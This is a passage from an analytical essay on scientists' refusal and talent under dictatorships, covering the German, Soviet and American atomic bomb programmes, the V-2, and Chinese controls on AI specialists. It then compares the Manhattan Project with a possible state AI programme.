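These cases suggest that a scientist can slow a programme by withholding work only if three conditions hold. The scientist must know what the work is for, be able to leave or at least stop working without ruin, and be hard to replace. Rotblat knew the purpose and could leave, but Los Alamos had plenty of other physicists. Markin knew the purpose and may have been hard to replace, but he couldn't leave. Pasechnik lacked the full facts for years.

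Individual refusals are unlikely to stop a project unless very few people could do the work. Suppose that any one of three people could solve a crucial problem, and that each refuses with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that all three refuse is one in eight. With 30 such people, it is about one in a billion. Real refusals aren't independent, because people persuade one another, so a government has good reason to keep refusers quiet. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

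A scientist who is replaceable in the laboratory can still badly damage a regime by defecting and exposing its work, as Pasechnik did. But someone outside has to believe the defector and be able to put pressure on the regime, and even then Moscow kept lying for more than two years.

Scientists who can't leave may also work slowly or badly on purpose. Nobody knows how often this happens, because skilled sabotage is hard to tell from ordinary failure, and scientists who simply failed have good reason to claim afterwards that they did so deliberately.

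### Refusal in AI work

China's government has made it harder for AI specialists to leave the country. Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that officials had begun telling them about wider travel restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The restrictions apply to well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also need Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. Leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits since early 2026, and Bloomberg's sources expected the list of restricted people to grow.

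New entry-exit rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September. Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) reports that the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they violate export controls and may endanger the country's technological security. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes a broader power over engineers, founders and specialists whose expertise threatens "industrial and technological security". Under that broader power, a researcher could lose the right to travel because of what they know, without breaking any rule.

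The restrictions on families don't yet apply to everyone. An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao that he and other staff with access to secrets had for years faced travel restrictions, even on trips to Hong Kong, but that his spouse and children could still travel and his children could study abroad.

These controls would have stopped Pasechnik's business trip if an official had doubted him. The family rule makes defection even harder, since a researcher who gets permission to attend a conference may have to leave a spouse and children behind. Bloomberg expects ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Most who leave early will do so before anyone knows whether they are hard to replace.

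The controls also suggest that Beijing considers its top AI researchers scarce, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because officials may care less about losing the researchers' labour than about what they would take with them. The restrictions on families came after Meta tried to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal and barred the two founders from leaving the country.

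A researcher who can't leave China can still resign, or ask to work on something harmless. But the researcher has to know which work is harmful, and most AI work is civilian and general-purpose. An engineer who finds a way to train language models with half as many chips has helped people who want homework done, and perhaps also a police force that wants to read everyone's messages. Nobody asks the engineer to work for the police, so there is no request to refuse. An engineer who trains a model under a tolerable government also can't refuse to let a worse government use it ten years later.

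This objection is largely right, but it also applies to other fields. Hahn had nothing to refuse in December 1938, when he was trying to find out what happened to uranium. Alibek uses the term "dark zones" for biological research whose results could serve either defence or attack, and says that outsiders often can't tell which the researchers intend. Rotblat concluded that even pure research soon finds applications, so he changed fields and spent the rest of his academic career on medical physics. An AI researcher could similarly choose an employer or a speciality without waiting for an unmistakably evil assignment, although a choice that early rests on a guess about how others will use the work.

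The intended use becomes clearer later, when someone has to adapt a general model to pick out dissidents or guide a drone. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Adapting an existing model usually takes less rare skill than inventing a better way to train one, and AI systems may take over some of that work too. The researchers who are hardest to replace therefore tend to know least about how a government will use their work.

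## How well dictatorships use their scientists

Critics of dictatorships often say that they waste talent, because dictators drive able people out, promote loyal people over competent ones, and meddle in technical work they don't understand. If the critics are right, evil regimes are less dangerous than the quality of their scientists suggests. There is strong evidence that expelling scientists does lasting damage. The evidence on loyalty and meddling is weaker, and several dictatorships have got excellent work out of their scientists.

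### Driving people out

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities after 1933, and Allied bombers later destroyed many of the buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare how much people and buildings contributed to research in German and Austrian science departments. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians while some departments lost nobody, and the bomb damage was just as uneven. Neither the Nazis nor the bomber crews picked departments because their research was getting worse, so if the departments that lost most then fell furthest behind their own earlier record, the losses were probably the cause.

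Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output in the long run. Losing a star scientist did much more damage than losing an average one. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) found a similar pattern in *War and Science in Ukraine*. They attribute most of the fall in Ukrainian research to the loss of people rather than buildings.

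Equipment may matter more in AI than it did in these departments. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) notes that the quick recovery Waldinger found is consistent with the equipment being basic and available for anyone to buy. A laboratory that lost thousands of export-controlled chips might not recover so easily. Waldinger also measured scientific publications rather than weapons, and a country can still build rockets after losing much of its university science.

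Waldinger's results show how much a dictatorship loses if it expels its scientists, but dictatorships don't have to expel them. The Soviet Union and China have tried to keep theirs from leaving.

### Loyalty over competence

A dictator may have good reason to appoint mediocre people. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why, using what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, a ruler chooses a vizier, or chief subordinate, and an enemy plotting to overthrow the ruler then invites the vizier to join. The vizier is rewarded for joining a strong enemy but executed for joining a weak one, and a competent vizier is better at telling which kind the enemy is.

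Suppose one in four of a ruler's enemies is strong. A vizier who can't tell which has a 75% chance of execution if he joins a plot, so he always stays loyal. A competent vizier turns down the three weak enemies, whom the ruler would have survived anyway, and joins the strong one. The ruler can try to pay him enough to stay loyal, but a competent vizier costs more. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to settle for mediocre viziers.

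In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. The model also applies better to managers than to scientists. Knowing physics doesn't make someone better at judging whether a coup would succeed, so a dictator can safely employ brilliant physicists. He has more to fear from whoever controls their budget, factories and guards. Saddam Hussein gave that job to his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who still defected to Jordan in 1995.

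### Meddling in technical work

Building an atomic bomb seems to have become harder over time, even though much of the science became public and most later governments already had experience with research reactors. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans counts 17 projects in which a government had committed itself to building a nuclear explosive. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average (5 for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea). Hymans warns that lists of nuclear projects are unreliable because governments hide their projects, though other lists show the same trend.

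Hymans explains the difference between early and later bomb projects with a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, strong institutions deter leaders from overriding experts on technical questions. In a "neo-patrimonial" state, a "big man" rules and officials practically expect him to interfere. Hymans thinks that scientists and engineers work well on a bomb only if they control how they do the work and care about the result. Most early projects belonged to legal-rational states and most later ones to neo-patrimonial states.

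Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* also rejects inspections and poverty as explanations for the slowdown. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were too weak before the 1990s to have caused it, and the states that failed had higher average incomes per person when they started than the states that succeeded.

His distinction does not separate good governments from evil ones, so a murderous regime with a professional civil service could do very well by it. Apartheid South Africa scored above the United States on the index of government capacity he used.

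Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the country's nuclear scientists responded eagerly to Saddam's order to build a bomb, but they spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium. According to Hymans's account, as summarised in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), the project was slowly making progress until Hussein Kamel took over in May 1987. Kamel abruptly dropped the existing enrichment method, which used magnets to separate the forms of uranium, in favour of gas centrifuges. He also relied on black-market suppliers and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. By the end of the 1991 war, the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium.

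China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, nine years after starting the project and three years ahead of schedule, although Mao interfered in nearly everything. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued expertise above political reliability. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which wrecked the nuclear submarine project and sent top scientists to work on pig farms. If Nie had only kept to the schedule, China would probably have had no bomb even a decade later.

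Reviewers accepted that good management matters but doubted that a state's institutions explain which projects are well managed. In a roundtable on the book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial and still ran the second most efficient bomb project in history. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, noted that Saddam left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they achieved little. Kampani blamed the scientist in charge, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who restricted contact between colleagues and rejected a proven design for the enrichment equipment. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and industry. Kampani asked why, if the regime was the problem, Iraq had succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

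Hymans replied in the roundtable that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people can overcome. He added that China's project did best when a more orderly faction around President Liu Shaoqi had more power than Mao's. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone who looks for an orderly faction behind a successful project can probably find one. A safer conclusion is that scientists need competent managers and some independence, and that a dictatorship can sometimes provide both.

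### The German bomb programme

Nazi leaders barely meddled in the physics of Germany's atomic bomb effort, so its failure is weaker evidence that tyranny wastes talent than it looks. Germany began with two rival uranium programmes. In April 1939 Abraham Esau, a Nazi supporter who headed physics at the Reich Research Council, organised a conference on uranium. Without his knowledge, the army was starting its own project under the physicist Kurt Diebner. When war broke out, the army ordered Esau's side to stop and took its uranium oxide, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020). Werner Heisenberg and Diebner then led separate groups of experimenters. Reed counts about 20 German "piles", as people then called experimental reactors, compared with about 60 American ones.

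#### The graphite error

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains the chain reaction. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite made by Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons.

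The Germans therefore relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs destroyed the plant's heavy-water equipment and 500 kg of the product. A year later, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the last shipment to Germany, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*.

Heisenberg blamed Bothe after the war, and many historians repeated the story. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked the experiment with a modern simulation and largely cleared him. Bothe had measured how far neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite before it absorbed them. He then calculated the absorption from this formula:

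a = 1 / (3N²sL²)

Here a is the absorption per atom, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, s is how strongly each atom scatters neutrons, and L is the distance the neutrons spread. Bothe's value for s was about a fifth too low, so his value for a was about a fifth too high. Enrico Fermi's American team used almost the same wrong value for s. With the correct value, the absorption per atom comes to 7.7 millibarns (a unit of absorption) for Siemens graphite, 4.1 for Fermi's best graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon.

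The main problem with the Siemens graphite was traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but some of the boron escapes during burning, which scientists didn't understand until the 1950s. He therefore blamed the carbon for the absorption. Several months later, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron, but Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly.

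Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was rational. The Americans could make theirs from an exceptionally pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke, while Siemens had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940. Their argument is convincing for the graphite Germany actually had. But Bothe wrongly ruled out even carbon made by the best processes known. If someone had combined his results with Hanle's, the programme might have looked for purer coke, though it may not have found enough in wartime.

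#### The reactor layouts

The poor reactor layouts are harder to excuse. Lumps of uranium spaced throughout the moderator in a three-dimensional lattice sustain a chain reaction better than flat layers do. In America, Leo Szilard had thought of the lattice by July 1939. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates the first German lattice to February 1945, when it brought Heisenberg's group very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Heisenberg's group was late even compared with Diebner's rival German group, which had got better results with cubes of uranium in 1943.

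Scientists in democracies made comparable mistakes. The British also measured graphite wrongly, and the Americans failed for two years to see that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons. The Americans and the British corrected each other's mistakes, but nobody corrected the Germans, whose government had expelled many of the people who could have done so.

#### The decision of 1942

By late 1941 the German advance had stalled outside Moscow and the economy was under strain. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the army's uranium research, told the institutes that the work had to be certain to yield an application "in the foreseeable future". The army soon cut most of its funding and handed control back to the Research Council. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that Heisenberg had concluded by then that a bomb was possible in principle but would take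 many years and more resources than Germany could spare in wartime. In June 1942 he met Albert Speer, the munitions minister, who backed a small reactor project, and Germany never attempted a crash programme to build a bomb.

Historians disagree about whether incompetence, lack of resources or reluctance best explains Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) supports the first explanation. It says the Germans never carefully estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, so they overestimated the difficulty. It also suggests that Heisenberg's colleagues were less enthusiastic than the Allied physicists and perhaps less talented. When the captured scientists at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was an atomic bomb. His improved calculation a week later was still inaccurate.

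Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information and the scientists' desperate wish not to have been completely outdone. Their remarks there mostly support the view that Germany did not build a bomb because the project lacked resources. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Reed's (2025) review of the book lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among several causes. The view that the scientists were reluctant to build a bomb has the weakest support, since Hahn and Bagge disputed it at Farm Hall.

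Germany probably had no bomb because it lacked the resources, and mistakes help to explain why it had no working reactor. The United States took 34 months from its full commitment in September 1942 to its first test. At the same speed, a German crash programme that began in June 1942 would have finished in April 1945, a few weeks before the surrender, but Germany would have had to match that speed with a smaller economy and under constant bombing. The army was therefore sensible to put its resources elsewhere. The programme is much better evidence of the harm done by expelling scientists than of the harm done by dictators' meddling.

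### The V-2

The same army did much better with rockets. It had employed the engineer Wernher von Braun since 1932, and it gave his team money, secrecy and a large site at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. The team built the V-2, the world's first long-range ballistic missile, which could carry about a ton of explosive some 320 km. It first flew successfully in October 1942.

The V-2 was a technical triumph but a poor use of resources. From September 1944, Germany fired about 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp, and killed about 5,000 people. Their warheads together contained less explosive than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated that the army's rocket programme cost about half a billion dollars, a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project but a similar burden relative to Germany's smaller economy. At least 10,000 concentration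 camp prisoners died in connection with V-2 production, about twice as many people as the rocket attacks killed.

Nazi Germany used its engineers' talent very effectively to build the V-2 rocket, but it chose the wrong technology. Hitler doubted the rocket until July 1943, when von Braun showed him a film of a launch, and he then gave it top priority. Nobody could overrule him and put the engineers to work on fighter aircraft or anti-aircraft missiles. A bad choice of project may protect the world less in AI, because a general-purpose model can be used for many purposes, including some that its developers never planned.

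### When repression feeds innovation

Repression can sometimes advance technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied this possibility in China's facial-recognition industry, combining data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, nearly 3 million government contracts, and the new software that AI companies registered with the authorities.

"AI-tocracy", a 2023 study of China, found that local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. Places with unrest might differ in other ways, such as faster economic growth, so the study also used the weather, which affects whether people gather to protest, and found similar results. The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI, while AI bought by other parts of the government made no such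 difference.

The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of this software was for commercial customers. The company was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues found that these companies' commercial software output grew more than that of companies with contracts from other government departments in the same places, so government money and connections alone don't explain the gain. Access to police data may explain it, because a company can reuse what it learns from police cameras in products for shops and offices. Companies without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

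The economists describe the new products as mostly incremental inventions. Facial recognition is also an especially favourable case, because the police want the product and own the data that improve it. They have no comparable advantage in the text and code used to train language models, and censorship may make some of that text harder to use. The study is therefore good evidence that repression can support innovation in surveillance, but weaker evidence that it can do so for frontier models.

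### When conversion is high

Dictatorships have got the most from their scientists when a powerful patron wanted the result and a capable manager kept politics out of the laboratory. The V-2 and the Chinese and Soviet bomb projects had both. It also helps if the ruler can tell whether the work is succeeding. Anyone can see whether a rocket flies, but a ruler who knows no physics can't easily judge a physicist's promises. Hibbs recounts how Juan Perón, Argentina's president after the Second World War, alienated his country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to have nuclear secrets.

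A ruler who knows little about AI can judge it relatively easily, because public tests rank the models and customers can switch to a better one. China's leading AI companies are mostly private and compete with one another. Officials restrict what the models may say and where some employees may travel, but they don't usually choose the training methods. Their approach is much closer to Nie Rongzhen's style of management than to Hussein Kamel's.

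That freedom might not last if AI became a source of political power. The head of a company that sells chatbots can't overthrow a government, so a dictator can safely let a brilliant person run it. But if the same company controlled the state's surveillance and armed drones, its head would be a vizier in Egorov and Sonin's sense, and the dictator would have good reason to prefer someone less capable. The regime would then get less from its scientists, though that loss might come too late to matter. Nie had to protect his experts only until the bomb worked, and Mao still had the bomb after he turned on the scientists.

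## What the Manhattan Project shows about talent

The United States had more first-rate physicists than Germany when it built the atomic bomb, but it also had more money, factories and electricity, and it was safe from bombing. According to Ord, the American programme cost $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945, with spending peaking in 1944 at about 0.4% of GDP. The total was large for one weapon, but the United States spent as much on the war as a whole every nine days. The programme for the B-29, the bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, cost about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club.

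At its peak in June 1944, the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and people kept quitting, so about 500,000 worked on it at some point. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 of them, or 1–2%, were scientists.

### Why scientists took only 8% of the money

About 60% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants enriched uranium. Another 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. About 8% paid for scientific work, split evenly between Los Alamos and research and development elsewhere.

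Scientists' share of the budget, 8% or roughly $150 million, understates their contribution to the result. The share was small because their salaries were low and there were few of them. Spending another $150 million on salaries would not have doubled the number of nuclear physicists, because training one takes years, and radar and other war projects needed the same people. When a construction worker quit, however, the project could hire another. Ord therefore treats scientists as a tightly limited resource, separate from money and ordinary labour.

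The scientists' share of the budget was also low because the project was in a hurry. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) that most of the cost came from the compressed schedule. Managers pursued several approaches at once instead of choosing between them. When they ran short of copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, they borrowed 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. A slower project could have tried one enrichment method at a time and built fewer plants. Scientists would then have taken a larger share of a smaller budget without being any more useful. Barak notes that many countries later built bombs, or came close, for much less money.

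### Insight and grind

Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", sudden progress by highly talented people, and "grind", steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labour. Most tasks need both, but the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima needed mainly grind, while the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki needed much more insight.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form the Hiroshima bomb used. Chemistry can't separate it from the rest because both forms react the same way. Workers at Oak Ridge had to use the tiny difference in weight, bending beams of uranium with magnets in one plant and pushing uranium gas through porous barriers in another. The bomb was fairly simple by comparison. An explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another, and together they were large enough to explode.

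Even this bomb began with an insight. In 1939 a French physicist published an estimate that a bomb would need at least 13 tons of uranium. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that with nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, "a pound or two" might be enough. Their estimate was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

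Plutonium was cheaper to produce. A reactor makes it from the common form of uranium, and chemists can separate it out. But reactor plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that starts the chain reaction too early. In a gun-type bomb, the plutonium would have blown itself apart before much of it had reacted. The scientists at Los Alamos had to surround a ball of plutonium with explosives shaped to crush it evenly from all sides, a method called implosion. They also had to design a device at the centre to release neutrons at the right moment.

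Ord thinks implosion probably wouldn't have been ready in time without three people: the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. If he is right, no part of the project is a clearer example of progress that money could not buy.

But the United States would have had the Hiroshima bomb even without any of the three. Implosion mainly increased the number of bombs the country could make. Shortly after the war, estimates put the plants' capacity at six uranium bombs and 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year, so implosion nearly tripled the total. The plutonium route also cost only about a third as much as the uranium one.

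Money can also make up for a missing insight. American engineers tried to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier form moves outwards, but they committed too early to a poor design and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and these were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The Manhattan Project succeeded without them because it could pay for Oak Ridge. A poorer country that missed the same idea might not have been able to build a bomb.

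### The five wartime programmes

The five major powers in the Second World War that had the necessary knowledge of physics all tried to develop nuclear energy or a bomb. Ord calls the result "something of a natural experiment".

| Country | Government support | Main advantages | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from October 1939, major from September 1942 | Money, industry, many scientists, excellent managers | A badly run committee for the first three years |
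| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | The best early theory | Too little spare industry in wartime |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | An early start and strong industry | Lost scientists, low priority after 1942, reliance on heavy water |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | Good physicists, who saw the need for fast neutrons | The German invasion, very little uranium, a mistaken reactor layout |
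| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | About 100 researchers | Very little uranium |

The wartime atomic bomb programs are a rough experiment, because the countries differed in many ways at once and only one of them succeeded. The United States had the most scientists, the largest economy and the safest territory, so comparing it with the others can't show how much each advantage contributed.

Comparing the United States with itself over time is more informative. Fermi and Szilard were already working on chain reactions in New York in 1939, but the government spent only $15 million on the work over the next three years, and more than 100 times as much in the three years after that. In 1941 the British sent over a report by their MAUD committee, which argued that a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant,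 an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two lobbied for a serious effort. For three years, then, the United States had much of the talent it needed but made little progress, because its government hadn't committed to the work.

But talented people also helped to win that commitment. The British programme began with the calculation by Frisch and Peierls, and its results persuaded the Americans. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. General Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", yet he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

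Britain is the best evidence that talent was not enough to build a bomb. It led the world in the theory in 1941 but could not spare the industrial capacity to enrich uranium, so in 1943 it sent its scientists to join the Americans. It did not test a bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union had physicists good enough to measure graphite correctly, which the British and Germans failed to do, but in 1943 its programme had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium. It tested a bomb in 1949, after spies had supplied the American design and Stalin had responded to Hiroshima by spending much more.

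Germany is harder to interpret. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left soon after Hitler came to power, as did half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933. The regime also wasted some of those who stayed, drafting many physicists into the army in the months before the invasion of Poland, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Ord thinks the shortage of exceptional scientists was the main thing that might have made Germany unable to build a bomb. He argues that industry was not the obstacle, because Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But if Neufeld's much lower estimate of the rocket's cost is right, Germany never showed that it could afford enrichment plants while fighting a war on two fronts, and more physicists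 would not have changed that.

The refugees also strengthened the Allied programme, though their contribution is easy to exaggerate. Of the three people Ord considers essential to implosion, only Teller fled Hitler. The other two, von Neumann and Kistiakowsky, had taken jobs in America before 1933. Ord attributes the strength of American science partly to the country's large network of well-funded universities.

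Management mattered at least as much as any one scientist's ideas. Ord suggests that the leadership of Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, may have been the most important individual contribution. Groves was an army engineer, so a count of a country's physicists would leave him out. Oppenheimer was a fine physicist, but Barak thinks he succeeded partly because he paid attention to his scientists' emotional needs. For example, he set aside time every week to meet Teller.

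Talent probably explains why the Allies knew by 1941 that a bomb was practical, and why they had two kinds by 1945. It does not explain why only the United States built one during the war, since Britain also had the talent but lacked the industry.

### How a state AI programme would differ

An evil regime's national programme to build frontier AI would resemble the Manhattan Project in needing scientists, factories and a determined government. Several differences would make the result more dangerous, and others would make it less so.

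#### Cost

Leading AI development now costs far more than the bomb did. The Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's money, according to Reuters figures quoted by TechRadar. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, about six times as much, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720–740 billion, much of it on AI.

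The difference is smaller as a share of the economy, but still large. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. If AI accounts for the increase, its share of GDP is about three times the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

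China spends much less on AI than the United States. In *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published in September 2026, Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI companies and telecoms firms to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) this year, or 15–20% of the American level. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, puts China's spending on data centres at about 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's peak share. A government determined to catch up could probably raise that. *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese officials were considering a plan to put about 2 trillion yuan into data centres over five years. State money could matter a good deal to a company like DeepSeek, whose founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*).

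The high cost keeps poorer regimes from building the most advanced AI. North Korea, Iran and Afghanistan together produce about 0.5% of the world's output, or very roughly $600 billion a year. The four American companies plan to spend more than that in 2026. North Korea built nuclear weapons, but it could not pay for an AI programme on this scale. This protection may not last, because Barak expects AI, like the bomb, to become much cheaper to build over time.

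#### The physical chokepoint

During the war the United States and Britain tried to monopolize the world's uranium, and by the end they controlled about 90% of the high-grade ore. This slowed the Soviet Union. Uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany let it start its first plutonium reactor about a year earlier than it otherwise would have. But low-grade ore is common, so no one could keep uranium from a determined government for long, and the enrichment plants were a greater obstacle.

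Advanced chips are probably easier to deny to a regime than uranium was, because few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. According to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), compute is scarce in China because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking technology. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has restricted sales of its high-end ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on chips. A regime needs chips to run its models as well as to train them, so losing access would hurt it even after the models were trained.

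The chip controls have gaps that wartime uranium controls did not. A company can use chips in another country, and *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese firms from renting overseas data centres full of Nvidia hardware. Chips also have millions of peaceful customers, so every restriction costs the sellers money. Rhodium Group notes that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, has been supplying more chips this year.

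#### Copying

Each atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium. Ord calculates that a uranium bomb cost about $97 million even after the United States had paid for the plants, and at the end of the war Oak Ridge needed about two months to produce enough uranium for one. Copying a trained AI model takes little more than the time to transfer a file. A regime with one powerful system can therefore run as many copies as its chips allow, which makes AI more dangerous in bad hands.

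#### Breadth of use

A government can do little with an atomic bomb except destroy a city or threaten to, and either invites retaliation. A regime can use AI every day to read messages, find disloyal citizens, guide weapons and design new ones, without deciding to start a war. For people living under the regime, this everyday use is probably the most dangerous difference between AI and the bomb.

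Between countries, the breadth of AI's uses may help defenders as well. Barak points out that software companies can use AI to fix weaknesses before hackers find them, and researchers can use it to prepare vaccines against engineered diseases. An atomic bomb can't shield anyone from another atomic bomb, although it may deter an attack. Barak thinks it is unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The answer probably depends on the kind of attack.

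AI's effects are also harder to predict. The MAUD committee estimated in 1941 that a bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb reached about 13,000. The estimate was made four years ahead, before anyone had produced a usable amount of fissile material, yet it was within a factor of four and good enough to plan with. No comparable calculation exists for what an AI model will be able to do in four years. A regime might therefore underinvest, as Germany did, or its enemies might fail to notice how dangerous it had become.

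#### Secrecy

The Manhattan Project hid its work from the American public much better than from rival governments. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of leading scientists had disappeared from the journals. Spies then supplied the details. Ord thinks important AI ideas would leak within about two months to two years even if a developer were as secure as Los Alamos.

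Most AI developers are much more open than Los Alamos was, because they sell their models and some let anyone download them. Leaks help whoever is behind. They would shorten an evil regime's lead in AI, but if the regime trailed, they would give it the results of research by scientists it had never employed. China is currently a little behind, so openness probably helps its government more than it hurts.

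#### Building the successor

AI is already helping to build more advanced versions of itself, according to George Lee of Goldman Sachs. An atomic bomb couldn't help anyone design a hydrogen bomb. Levin and Maas discuss the possibility that an AI system as capable as a person could improve itself repeatedly and soon far surpass people. The country in the lead might then pull further ahead, whereas the American lead in atomic bombs lasted only four years.

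This difference also weakens the main lesson of the wartime budget. Scientists were scarce in 1943 because no amount of money could produce thousands more of them by 1945. If AI can do a scientist's work, a government can get more of that work done by running more copies of the AI, up to the limit of its chips.

### Does the analogy mislead?

Joseph Martin and Marta Halina think comparing AI with the Manhattan Project does more harm than good. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), they argue that people who make the comparison borrow the project's reputation for success without having its advantages. By 1942 physicists already understood the relevant science and had a clear technical problem to solve. The United States had an unusual concentration of experts and could direct them towards one goal. It also had nearly unlimited money and an urgent fear of the Nazis.

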